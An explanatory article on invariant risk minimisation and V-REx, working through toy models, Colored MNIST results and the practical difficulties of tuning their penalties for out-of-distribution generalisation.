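# Invariant risk minimisation and V-REx: learning features that hold across environments, and why this needs real environments

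## What problem are IRM and V-REx meant to solve?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) are machine-learning methods that aim to train a predictor that still works when conditions change after training. A predictor is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns a guess at its label. Both methods need training data in several batches, each collected under different conditions, such as in different hospitals, countries or years, or with different instruments. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed IRM in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). It looks for features for which the same prediction rule is best in every batch. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced V-REx, which penalises a predictor whose average error differs from batch to batch.

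The usual illustration is a thought experiment in which someone trains a neural network to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the network can reach a low training error with the shortcut of labelling green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels. It then misclassifies a cow on a sandy beach. Nothing went wrong in the training itself, since the shortcut was accurate on the training data.

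Real systems do this too. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes a commercial image tagger that was 99% confident of a cow in an Alpine pasture but did not list "cow" among its top five labels for a cow on a beach. It also reports results for a network trained on animal pictures from ten wildlife camera locations in the American Southwest. The network misclassified 19.06% of new pictures from those locations and 41.04% of pictures from nine locations not used in training. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the second was still more than twice the first, so the scenery around the animal is probably not the whole explanation. The network is old, so the doubling matters more now than the absolute error rates.

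Suppose the cow pictures are sorted by country, and 80% of the cows stand on green pasture in one country and 90% in the other. Green is a strong clue in both, but its strength varies between countries while the look of a cow stays the same. IRM and V-REx both try to use this kind of variation during training to identify which clues to drop.

### The terms

An *environment* is a set of data collected under one set of conditions, with its own probability distribution over inputs X and labels Y. The *environment label* is the record of which environment an example came from. The *risk* of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there,

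R^e(f) = E[ ℓ(f(X^e), Y^e) ],

where the loss ℓ is a number that grows with the size of the mistake, for instance the squared difference between guess and truth. Ordinary training is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM): pool all the training examples and minimise the average loss, ignoring the environment labels.

*Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation* means performing well on data from an environment that was absent from training. Arjovsky and colleagues turn this into a target by taking the worst case:

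R^OOD(f) = max R^e(f), over all e in E_all.

E_all contains the training environments and every other environment that could arise, and data exist for almost none of them. This measure is the predictor's performance in the environment where it does worst.

The target cannot be reached without an assumption that links the unseen environments to the seen ones. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) states the standard assumption, that there is some function Φ of the input for which P^e(Y | Φ(X)) is the same in every environment e. An *invariant feature* is one whose relation to the label is the same in every environment considered. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label varies between environments. Whether a feature counts as invariant depends on which environments are considered, because its relation to the label can be the same in two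 countries and different in a third.

Environments can differ through *covariate shift*, where the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays fixed, or through *concept shift*, where that relation changes. Recent work usually allows for both at once. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) does this, using the example of diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays taken at several hospitals.

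If P(Y | X) is the same everywhere, the whole input is already an invariant feature, and a method that only looks for invariance has nothing to add to ERM. Strictly speaking, the cow example belongs to this case. A person can tell a cow from a camel on any background, so the label's relation to the whole picture hardly changes between countries, although its relation to the background does. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge in the dialogue that closes their paper that ERM has a good chance of succeeding when people write the labels by looking at the inputs, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Their better example is an X-ray labelled with the result of a biopsy on the same patient, since the image does not determine the label. In *Learning Representations using Causal Invariance*, his slides on the same work, Bottou says that the input frequently does determine the label, and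 lists these cases as needing some other remedy.

### Three variables and two environments

Arjovsky and colleagues make the problem exact with a small *structural equation model*, which is a list of equations that each compute one variable from its direct causes plus independent noise:

- X₁ = noise with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

So X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. An *intervention* replaces one or more of the equations, which creates a new environment. It can change the equations for X₁ and X₂ in any way. It can also raise or lower the noise in Y within a finite range, but it cannot change the average value of Y given X₁. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20.

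Least-squares regression picks the weights that minimise the mean squared error. It gives the results below in each environment. The errors follow directly from the equations.

| Inputs used | Weights, σ² = 10 | Weights, σ² = 20 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ only | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

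The weights in the last row are 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂. They come from treating X₁ and X₂ as two noisy readings of Y, with noise variances σ² and 1. The best weighted average weights each reading in proportion to the inverse of its noise variance, so the weights change when σ² changes. Only the regression on X₁ alone has a weight that stays the same.

That stable rule has by far the highest training error of the three. Its error is 11 times that of the full regression in one environment and 21 times in the other, so no procedure that ranks predictors by training error will choose this rule.

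The advantage of the rule Ŷ = X₁ shows up only outside the training environments. Regression on the two training environments, pooled in equal parts, gives weights of about 0.06 on X₁ and 0.94 on X₂. In a new environment where σ² = 10 and the noise in X₂ has variance 100 instead of 1, the pooled rule's mean squared error rises to about 88, while the error of the rule based on X₁ stays at 10. An intervention that sets X₂ to one million would raise the pooled rule's error far more. Since nothing bounds X₂, Ŷ = X₁ is the only one of these predictors that uses the inputs and has a finite worst-case risk. A constant guess, which is a regression on no features, would also be stable, but it predicts poorly. A usable method therefore needs low error as well as invariance.

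### Why the older approaches miss the stable rule

ERM fails in the way just described: the pooled data reward a heavy weight on X₂. One might hope to do better by guarding against the worst environment. *Robust optimisation* over the training environments minimises the largest training risk, usually after subtracting a baseline r_e for each environment so that a noisy one does not dominate:

minimise over f the maximum, over training environments e, of R^e(f) − r_e.

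For a rule with weights a₁ and a₂, the risk in this example is σ²[(1 − a₁ − a₂)² + (1 − a₂)²] + a₂². This grows with σ², so with no baselines the environment with σ² = 20 is always the worst, and the procedure returns that environment's regression, (0.05, 0.95). If the baseline is the variance of Y in each environment, one of the choices in the literature, the other environment becomes the worst and the answer is (0.09, 0.91). Both answers are far from (1, 0). More generally, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild regularity conditions, a solution of the robust problem is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, with no negative weights. Robust optimisation is, in effect, ERM with the environments mixed in different proportions, and here every such mixture puts a weight between 0.91 and 0.95 on X₂.

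So robust optimisation protects only against new mixtures of the old environments. Bottou illustrates this limit with search queries logged over four days. Queries about going back to school become rarer each day, while queries about a seminar become more common. In any mixture of the four days, the frequency of each kind of query lies between its values on the first and fourth days, but on the fifth day it may well fall outside that range.

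A different approach, *domain adaptation*, learns features whose distribution is the same in all environments, often by training them so that a second network cannot predict from them which environment an example came from. This fails in the three-variable model. The variance of a combination aX₁ + bX₂ is σ²[(a + b)² + b²] + b², which is equal at σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if a and b are both zero, so matching distributions rules out every nonzero linear feature, including X₁. The distribution of X₁ does change between environments, but this is harmless because Y depends on X₁ in the same way in all of them.

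Matching features across environments can also hurt in classification. Suppose 50% of examples are positive in one environment and 90% in another, and nothing else differs. Matched features force the predictor to label the same share of examples positive in both. If it labels half of them positive, it must be wrong on at least 40% of the second environment, where a classifier trained on the first without matching would have worked well. Arjovsky and colleagues put the best possible accuracy in this example at 20%, which looks like a slip, since a minimum error of 40% allows 60% accuracy. Some versions match the features separately within each label, which removes this problem, but they can still reject a stable rule when the mix of inputs changes.

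### Invariant causal prediction

The idea of searching directly for the stable relation comes from statistics. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) started from a known property of causal models, which is that the distribution of Y given all its direct causes does not change if an experimenter interferes with any variables other than Y. They used this property to find the causes from data collected in several environments. They looked for sets of variables given which the distribution of Y is the same in every environment, and used those sets to infer which variables cause Y.

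Invariant causal prediction goes through every subset of the candidate variables and tests whether a single regression of Y on those variables fits all the environments, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of the leftover errors. It then returns only the variables that belong to every subset that passed. The true set of causes passes with high probability, and when it does, any variable shared by all the passing subsets must be a cause. With tests at the 5% level, the chance of naming any variable that is not a cause is at most 5%. The method is conservative, so it may name few causes or none.

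One of their examples comes from yeast genes. The activity of the gene YMR321C clearly varied more when other genes had been knocked out than in undisturbed cells, so it was not stable on its own. After accounting for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference between the two sets of data was no longer significant. That makes YPL273W a candidate cause of YMR321C's activity, though finding one subset of genes that passes this test does not prove causation.

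IRM takes over the principle and tries to escape the limits. The most obvious is cost: 20 candidate variables have about a million subsets, and 30 have about a billion. Peters and colleagues suggest capping the number of causes, or screening the variables first with an ordinary regression method, and for a few dozen measured quantities that can be enough. It does not help with photographs. There the observed variables are pixels, and no subset of pixels is the cause of anything being a cow. The method presupposes that somebody has already measured the causal variables and listed them among the candidates. (There is an extension for hidden variables that affect both Y and its causes, but it makes the search harder still, because simple regression no longer finds the right coefficients.)

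Invariant causal prediction also fails on the three-variable example. Regressing Y on X₁ gives the same coefficient in both environments, but the errors have variance 10 in one and 20 in the other. Given enough data, the test therefore rejects {X₁} along with the other three subsets, and the method identifies no cause. Arjovsky and colleagues require only that the best prediction from the features be the same in every environment, and let the amount of noise around it differ.

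### What shuffling destroys

IRM and V-REx, like robust optimisation, feature matching and invariant causal prediction, depend on environment labels, which standard practice in machine learning discards. Most learning theory assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution, and practitioners make this true by shuffling the data. For example, the handwritten digits in the original NIST collection came from different writers under different conditions. The people who built MNIST, the benchmark that nearly everyone used afterwards, redistributed the digits so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. This made the test easier to pass, but it also erased the evidence of which properties of a digit hold from one writer to the next.

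Bottou writes in his slides, "Nature does not shuffle the data. We do!" One of his examples is a program that decides whether a person in an image is making a phone call. In still photographs, a person near a phone is usually on a call, because that is when people take the picture. Film frames show the same bias more weakly, since they include the moments just before and after the call. Keeping the two sources separate reveals that nearness to a phone is an unreliable clue. Similarly, if the cow images from the two countries are merged in equal numbers, 85% of the cows stand on green pasture, and the merged file doesn't record that the figure was 80% in one country and 90% in the other.

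## How does IRM look for features that hold in every environment?

IRM splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which computes features from the input, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction. In a neural network, w is usually the last layer and Φ is everything before it. Suppose we freeze Φ and train a separate w on the cow pictures from each country. If Φ includes the background colour, the two classifiers will differ, because green is stronger evidence of a cow in one country than in the other. The same classifier will be best in both countries if Φ includes only the animal's appearance. IRM searches for a Φ for which the separately trained classifiers would be the same.

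Arjovsky and colleagues write this as a constrained problem:

minimise over Φ and w the sum of R^e(w ∘ Φ) over the training environments,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w.

Here w ∘ Φ means "apply Φ, then w". The constraint enforces invariance, while minimising the sum favours accuracy and so rules out constant guesses, which are stable but useless.

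### What the constraint means

With squared error, the best single guess for a group of examples is their average label. Take all the examples in environment e for which Φ outputs some value h. A classifier that is free to choose its answer for each h separately does best by answering E[Y^e | Φ(X^e) = h], the average label of that group. If one classifier is best in two environments, its answer at h must equal both averages, so

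E[Y^e | Φ(X^e) = h] = E[Y^e′ | Φ(X^e′) = h].

Conversely, if the averages agree at every h, the classifier that outputs the common average is best in both environments.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, leads to the same condition. If the labels are −1 and +1 and the group's average label is m, the best output is the log-odds log[(1 + m)/(1 − m)]. Different values of m give different log-odds, so the best outputs are equal exactly when the averages are equal. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives the proof for both losses.

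In the three-variable model, Φ = X₁ satisfies the condition and Φ = X₂ does not, as the regression weights for the two environments already showed. However, the condition only applies to values of h that occur in both environments. If Φ retained a hospital's watermark from an X-ray, no value of h would occur in two hospitals, so there would be nothing to compare.

### Turning the constraint into a penalty

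The constrained problem is hard to solve directly. Checking a single Φ means finding the best classifier for each environment, which is a training problem in itself, and gradient descent changes Φ thousands of times. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty:

minimise the sum over e of R^e(w ∘ Φ) + λ · D(w, Φ, e),

where D measures how far w is from being the best classifier in environment e, and λ sets how strongly this counts against average risk.

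They derive D for the case of squared loss and a linear w, where the best classifier has a formula. Writing Φ for the row of features and Φᵀ for the same features as a column,

w_e = E[ΦᵀΦ]⁻¹ E[ΦᵀY].

The squared distance between w and w_e is an obvious but poor choice for D, because it can grow as the representation approaches the right one. The three-variable model shows this. Let the representation be (X₁, c·X₂), where c controls how much of the spurious variable gets through, and let w = (1, 0), so that the predictor is the stable rule Ŷ = X₁. The right representation has c = 0. For any other c, the best classifier in the environment with σ² = 10 is (0.09, 0.91/c), because regression undoes the scaling. At c = 0.01, its second weight is about 91 and its squared distance from w is about 8,265. At c = 0, the representation no longer contains X₂, so (1, 0) is a best classifier and the distance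 is zero.

So this penalty is very large just beside the right answer, c = 0, and drops to zero only at that point. Gradient descent moves downhill, which here means away from c = 0 on both sides. As c grows, the penalty falls towards 0.83. Arjovsky and colleagues write that it approaches zero, but in this example the mismatch in the first weight alone contributes 0.83. They also tried heavily regularising the regression, but this did not fix the problem.

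Their solution is to avoid the matrix inverse. The best linear classifier satisfies the *normal equations*, E[ΦᵀΦ]w = E[ΦᵀY], so one can measure how badly w violates them:

D = ‖E[ΦᵀΦ]w − E[ΦᵀY]‖².

This penalty is zero exactly when w is a best linear classifier for environment e. In the example, it equals 100c² in one environment and 400c² in the other. Both are smooth functions with their minimum at c = 0, so gradient descent can find that minimum.

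### Fixing the classifier at 1

The new penalty still has a loophole. Multiplying all the features by 0.01 and the classifier's weights by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but reduces the penalty by a factor of 10,000. Training could therefore make the penalty arbitrarily small without changing the predictor.

Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing w in advance. This does not reduce the range of predictors available, because Φ can make any change of scale or mixing of features that w would have made. The task is now to find a Φ for which this fixed w is the best classifier in every environment. They choose w = (1, 0, …, 0), which ignores every feature except the first, so the others can be dropped. Φ then has a single output, which is the prediction itself, and the classifier multiplies it by 1.0.

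It may seem that nothing is left to test. But one can still ask whether 1.0 is the best multiplier. For a single output and the loss ½(wΦ − Y)², the slope of the risk with respect to the multiplier, taken at w = 1, is

E[(Φ − Y)Φ] = E[Φ²] − E[ΦY],

which is the violation of the normal equation. The same slope exists for any differentiable loss, and if the loss is convex a slope of zero means that 1.0 is the best multiplier. That gives the practical method, called IRMv1:

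minimise over Φ the sum over e of R^e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R^e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)².

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe the penalty as measuring how much a small rescaling of the representation would improve it. If a diagnostic model's predictions are underconfident in one hospital and overconfident in another, scaling its outputs up would help in the first and scaling them down would help in the second, and IRMv1 penalises both errors. When there are several classes, Arjovsky and colleagues multiply all the outputs by one shared multiplier of 1.0, while Choe and colleagues give each output its own multiplier.

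The three-variable model shows how much this modest test can do. For a rule a₁X₁ + a₂X₂, the slope in the environment with variance σ² is zero when

a₁² + 2a₁a₂ + 2a₂² − a₁ − 2a₂ + a₂²/σ² = 0.

Only the last term on the left depends on the environment. Subtracting the equation for σ² = 20 from the one for σ² = 10 leaves a₂²/20 = 0, so a₂ must be zero, and then a₁ is either 0 or 1. The only linear rules that satisfy both equations are therefore "always guess zero" and the stable rule Ŷ = X₁. The stable rule has the lower risk, so IRM picks it, which none of the older methods did.

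For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the test with a single multiplier is as general as one with a linear classifier on many features. The test is weaker than requiring equal averages at every h, so some predictors can pass it without being invariant in the original sense. It also makes the optimisation harder. Each environment's equation describes an ellipse (an ellipsoid when there are more variables), and the solutions lie where these surfaces meet. The zero predictor, which is useless, is always one of them, so the starting point can determine which solution training reaches.

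### The two-bit model

Kamath and colleagues reduce the best-known test of IRM, a set of coloured digits, to two bits. The label Y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The "shape" bit differs from Y 25% of the time in every environment. The "colour" bit differs from Y 10% of the time in the first training environment and 20% in the second. Colour therefore predicts Y better than shape in both training environments, but only shape has the same error rate in every environment. The loss for a prediction f is ½(f − Y)².

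Take a predictor that uses only colour, f = c × colour. The average of f² is c². The average of fY is c times the share of cases where colour is right minus the share where it is wrong, which is 0.8c in the first environment and 0.6c in the second. The slopes are therefore

c² − 0.8c and c² − 0.6c.

The first slope is zero at c = 0.8 and the second at c = 0.6. The only value at which both are zero is c = 0, where the predictor ignores colour. For a shape-only predictor, both slopes are c² − 0.5c and are zero at c = 0.5, which is how IRMv1 distinguishes shape from colour.

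The table compares four predictors. ERM uses both bits. When shape and colour agree, it predicts their common sign with magnitude 0.89, and when they disagree, it predicts the sign of colour with magnitude 0.31. In the test environment, colour is wrong 90% of the time. Kamath and colleagues give the ERM predictor and its test risk, and the remaining entries follow from the definitions.

| Predictor | Summed training risk | Summed penalty (before multiplying by λ) | Test risk |
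|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Shape only, c = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Colour only, c = 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.0098 | 1.305 |
| ERM, both bits | 0.44 | 0.0036 | 0.985 |

λ must be large because the penalties are tiny next to the differences in risk. Colour at c = 0.7 has a training risk 0.24 lower than the shape rule and a penalty of 0.0098, so λ has to reach about 25 before shape has the lower total. The ERM predictor's total stays below that of the shape rule until λ is about 87. The penalties are small because the two environments differ by only ten percentage points in how often colour is wrong. A compromise between them is nearly the best choice in each, so the slopes at the compromise are small, and squaring makes them smaller.

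A large λ can also leave the predictor almost useless. Suppose training begins with a weak reliance on shape, c = 0.1. Raising c lowers the summed risk at a rate of 0.8, but it raises the summed penalty at a rate of 0.048, because the penalty has to rise before it falls back to zero at c = 0.5. With any λ above about 17, gradient descent therefore shrinks c. If λ is large, c settles just above zero, for example at about 0.01 when λ is 100. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an attempt to reproduce the coloured-digit experiment, reports a similar problem with real networks. When the penalty's weight was too high, Φ converged to a constant and accuracy stuck at 50% in every environment. When the weight was too low, the result was ordinary ERM. Starting with no penalty and raising it later helped most, since the network then first learns something as it would under ERM.

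In the two-bit model, the penalty rises from 0.0036 at the ERM solution to 0.013 halfway along the straight line to the invariant solution, then drops to zero. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) maps the same penalty landscape and finds that the path between the two solutions often includes such a rise. Success with IRMv1 therefore depends on the training schedule as well as the objective.

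### Estimating the penalty from samples

These calculations use exact averages, but a network usually trains on mini-batches, which are small random samples of the data. Squaring a noisy slope biases the penalty upward, because the square of a noisy estimate equals, on average, the square of the true value plus the variance of the noise. For the shape rule at c = 0.5, one example contributes −0.25 to the slope when shape is right and 0.75 when it is wrong. The mean is zero, so the true penalty is zero, but the variance is 0.1875. With batches of 100, squaring the batch average would give this invariant rule an average penalty of about 0.0019 per environment, while the colour rule's true penalty is only 0.0049 per environment.

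Arjovsky and colleagues avoid the bias by drawing two independent mini-batches from the same environment, computing the slope on each, and multiplying the two slopes. The noise in one batch is unrelated to the noise in the other, so the product has the right expected value, though a single product, unlike a true square, can be negative. Their sample code shuffles an environment's examples, then computes one slope from the even-numbered examples and the other from the odd-numbered ones.

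### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST is the image version of the two-bit problem, and most later work on IRM has used it at some point. Arjovsky and colleagues made it from the MNIST digits in three steps:

- The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
- They flip the label at random in 25% of cases, so even a perfect reader of digits can be right only 75% of the time.
- They colour the digit red or green according to the flipped label, but use the wrong colour with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

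The label noise is essential because without it shape would predict the label perfectly, and ERM would favour shape. The noise makes shape correct in only 75% of the pooled training data, while colour is correct in 85%. Each training environment has 25,000 images. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
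| IRM (IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images (the "oracle") | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75% | 75% |

The oracle receives no colour information, so it shows what the same kind of network achieves when someone removes the spurious feature by hand. ERM behaves as the two-bit model predicts. Its training accuracy is slightly above 85%, the most any rule could reach on fresh data from those environments, so it must also have memorised some of the random label flips. Its test accuracy is far below chance, though above the 10% that colour alone would give.

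IRM's accuracy is about 17 points lower than ERM's in training and about 50 points higher in the test. Arjovsky and colleagues say that the oracle does only slightly better than IRM, which understates a gap of six points when chance is 50%. They also checked invariance directly, by plotting how often the label is 1 at each value of the network's output. The curves for the different environments lie much closer together for IRM than for ERM, but they separate at extreme outputs. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that too few examples fall there for the penalty to detect small differences.

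Choe and colleagues reran the experiment with the original training configuration and got 66.2% for IRMv1 and 70.6% for the greyscale network. They then made shape unstable too, by giving the two training environments different rates of label noise that still averaged 25%. With a gap of 5 percentage points between the rates, IRMv1 still reached 70.4% on the test. At 10 points, which is also the gap for colour, accuracy was close to 50%, and with larger gaps it fell towards ERM's level. IRMv1 therefore appears to favour whichever clue varies less, and it doesn't need a perfectly invariant feature. This is reassuring for real data, where few relations are exactly constant.

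The effect also appears in text. In the same paper, Choe and colleagues built a text version from sentences labelled positive or negative, with a final full stop or exclamation mark in place of colour. With the punctuation reversed, accuracy was 30.4% for ERM and 61.4% for IRMv1, compared with 61.5% for a model trained on unaltered text. But here too the experimenters planted a single spurious clue and made its strength differ between the environments.

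### Tuning on the test environment

A serious weakness of the Colored MNIST result is that the IRM settings were tuned on the test environment. According to Kamath and colleagues, Arjovsky's group trained IRM networks with randomly drawn settings and kept the one with the highest worst-case accuracy across the training and test environments. They chose ERM's settings arbitrarily. *Fishr* (2021), which introduced a later method for the same problem, lists the winning settings from this 50-trial search, including a λ of about 91,257 and a warm-up of 190 steps before the full penalty applies. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* repeats the test accuracies of 17.1%, 66.9% and 73.0% in its comparison, and strikes through results that came from tuning on the test set.

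The 66.9% therefore shows that some setting of IRMv1 finds the stable feature, but not that someone could have found that setting without test data. In real use, nobody has data from the environment that matters. Kamath and colleagues tested this by training 100 networks for each method with random settings, using squared loss. IRMv1 had clearly lower test loss than ERM. But when they selected the network that did best on the IRMv1 objective in the training environments, its test loss was notably worse than that of always predicting zero.

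Arjovsky and colleagues also have evidence to which this objection doesn't apply. They ran IRMv1 on artificial regression problems, larger versions of the three-variable model with ten stable and ten spurious variables, and chose λ using one of the three training environments. IRM recovered the true weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight variants, and in most of them its error was orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. But those problems are linear, and the difficulty with λ seems to be worst for neural networks.

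Tuning on test data remained normal for Colored MNIST. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) calls it standard practice and tries λ from 50 to 5,000 for IRM on that basis. The independent reproduction's author also stopped training once the test accuracy looked acceptable, while admitting that this was bad practice, and could find no principled stopping rule that used only the training environments. The author suggests holding out a whole environment for choosing the settings, which would raise the minimum to four environments: two for training, one for validation and one for the test.

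## How does V-REx differ from IRM?

IRM requires one classifier to be the best in every environment. V-REx requires only that the predictor's risk be the same in every environment, so it doesn't need to split the predictor into a representation and a classifier. The idea grew out of robust optimisation, which protects only against mixtures of the training environments because it never gives an environment a negative weight. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* allows negative weights.

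### Allowing negative weights

The first method in the paper is minimax risk extrapolation (minimax REx). It minimises over predictors f

max over weights q_e of Σ q_e R^e(f), where the weights sum to 1 and none is below q_min.

With q_min = 0 this is ordinary robust optimisation. When q_min is negative, the largest total comes from giving every environment except the worst the smallest allowed weight. With m environments, the worst one then gets 1 − (m − 1)q_min, and the maximum has a closed form:

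(1 − m·q_min) · max R^e(f) + q_min · Σ R^e(f).

For two environments, the minimax REx objective equals the average risk plus (½ − q_min) times the absolute difference between the two risks. It therefore penalises unequal risks, and the penalty grows as q_min falls.

The method is called "extrapolation" because a weighted average of risks is the risk on the same weighted average of the data distributions. In the two-bit model, colour is wrong between 10% and 20% of the time in every ordinary mixture of the training environments. Weights of −7 and 8 give −7 × 10% + 8 × 20% = 90%, which is the test environment. Minimax REx with q_min = −7 therefore guards against the test environment without any data from it. Not every combination is meaningful, since swapping the two weights gives an "environment" in which colour is wrong −60% of the time.

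In the two-bit model, minimax REx has to extrapolate as far as q_min = −3 to stop using colour. Robust optimisation returns roughly 0.35 × shape + 0.49 × colour, which still relies on colour. At q_min = −3, colour is wrong half the time in the extrapolated environment, so it carries no information, and minimax REx returns the shape-only rule with c = 0.5. It returns the same rule for every lower q_min.

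Extrapolation only works along directions in which the training environments differ. Shape noise is 25% in both, so no choice of weights can produce an environment with a different amount of it. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024) notes more generally that the extrapolation depends on how diverse the training environments are.

### Penalising the variance

V-REx replaces the maximum with a variance:

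minimise over f the average of R^e(f) + λ · Var(R^1(f), …, R^m(f)).

At λ = 0, V-REx is the same as ERM, and increasing λ pushes the risks towards equality. (The original formula sums the risks instead of averaging them, which only rescales λ.) With two environments, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference between the risks, whereas minimax REx uses the absolute difference. The squared difference has no kink where the risks are equal, which probably explains why *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* found V-REx more stable and effective than minimax REx.

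The table applies V-REx to the same four predictors as before, again with the loss ½(f − Y)².

| Predictor | Risk, colour wrong 10% | Risk, colour wrong 20% | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Shape only, c = 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Colour only, c = 0.7 | 0.185 | 0.325 | 0.0049 |
| ERM, both bits | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.0026 |

Switching from the colour rule to the shape rule doubles the risk in the easier environment, where the low risk came from colour, and raises it slightly in the harder one. A method that only lowers training risks would not make this switch. But as colour becomes wrong more often, the shape rule's risk stays at 0.375, while the colour rule's risk rises by 0.14 for every ten percentage points and reaches 1.305 in the test environment.

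The gradient of the V-REx objective shows how training brings this about. It is a weighted sum of the environments' gradients, in which environment e has the weight

(1/m) · [1 + 2λ(R^e − average risk)].

These weights sum to 1, and the weight is negative for any environment whose risk is more than 1/(2λ) below the average. For the colour rule with λ = 100, the weights are −6.5 and 7.5. The next training step is therefore the one ERM would take in an environment where colour is wrong 85% of the time. *Risk Variance Penalization* (2020) objects that V-REx does not follow from the risk-extrapolation framework. This is a fair objection to the original derivation, but the calculation above connects V-REx to that framework.

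Like IRMv1, V-REx needs a large λ. In the two-bit model, the best predictor at λ = 100 is about 0.46 × shape + 0.25 × colour, and its test risk is 0.56, which is worse than always guessing zero. At λ = 1,000, the weight on colour falls to 0.04 and the test risk to 0.40.

### Which penalty is easier to train with?

A shape-only rule has equal risks in the two environments for any value of c, so V-REx never penalises it. This avoids one problem with IRMv1, whose penalty can keep c close to zero. The V-REx variance also falls steadily along the straight line from the ERM solution to the shape rule, while the IRMv1 penalty rises before it falls. However, a poor predictor can also have equal risks. In V-REx, only the average-risk term favours c = 0.5 over c = 0.1, whereas IRMv1 penalises c = 0.1 because scaling the output up would reduce the risk in both environments.

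The two-bit model is given shape and colour as inputs, but a neural network must learn to extract them. In the Colored MNIST experiments of *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, V-REx reached 55.2% test accuracy from random initialisation and 71.6% after ERM pretraining. IRM reached 52.5% and 69.7%. Before the network has useful features, either penalty pushes it towards predicting the same thing for every image.

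Raising λ too late is also a mistake, because a large network can eventually memorise its training data, including label noise. Every training risk is then close to zero, so the variance is too, and the slopes that IRMv1 penalises also vanish. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that long ERM training on Colored MNIST minimised both penalties although neither was in the loss. The best time to raise λ there was after the network had learned predictive features but before it began to memorise, roughly when the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on held-out data from the same mix started to grow. The paper presents this as a hypothesis that needs testing on other tasks.

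With the settings from the original IRM experiment and only the penalty replaced, V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy on Colored MNIST and minimax REx 66.1%, compared with 66.9% for IRM and 22.3% for robust optimisation. The differences between the first three are small compared with the variation between runs, and the settings were tuned on the test environment. On the DomainBed image benchmarks, with settings chosen on training environments, V-REx performed about as well as ERM.

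### Covariate shift

Under pure covariate shift, searching for invariance adds nothing to ERM. V-REx may still produce a different predictor, because a predictor that does worse on some kinds of input has higher risk in environments where those inputs are common, and V-REx penalises differences in risk between environments.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* illustrates this with a model too weak to tell two kinds of input apart. To put numbers on the idea, suppose a screening model must label patients ill or healthy but cannot tell them apart. The loss is 3 for missing an ill patient and 1 for a false alarm. In the two training hospitals, 5% and 15% of patients are ill, so always answering "healthy" has risks of 0.15 and 0.45. ERM, robust optimisation and IRM all choose this answer, since no other constant answer does better in either hospital. In a hospital where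 80% of patients are ill, the same answer has a risk of 2.4.

With a very large λ, V-REx instead predicts "ill" at random three times out of four. Its risk is then 0.75 in every hospital, whatever the share of ill patients, which is the lowest worst-case risk this model can achieve. But its risk in both training hospitals is much higher, so this strategy is worthwhile only if the model could realistically be used in a hospital like the third.

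The same paper tests the claim on three variants of Colored MNIST. Colour remains spurious in all of them, and the training environments also differ in one of the following ways:

- *Class imbalance*: the share of digits from 0 to 4 differs. This also changes how common each label is, so it is not pure covariate shift.
- *Digit imbalance*: the share of the digits 1, 2, 6 and 7 differs, and the digits 0 and 5 are left out.
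- *Colour imbalance*: red and green each come in two versions, and the mix of versions differs.

A number p sets the imbalance. At p = 0 the two training environments share no inputs of the relevant kind, and at p = 0.5 there is no imbalance. With the original IRM settings, V-REx clearly outperformed IRM in all three variants. To check whether the choice of settings explained IRM's results, the experimenters tried 340 random combinations for each value of p and counted how often each method exceeded 50% accuracy. At small values of p, IRM never did. At p = 0.1, V-REx did so in 4.4% of trials for class imbalance and 23.7% for digit imbalance. For colour imbalance, it did so in 2.0% of trials at p = 0.2.

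V-REx sometimes succeeded, but it failed under most settings. In the colour variant, about 7 of 340 combinations were good, and someone without test data would have had to find them. At high values of p, V-REx had the lower success rate of the two because it more often learned degenerate rules such as "the opposite of what the colour suggests".

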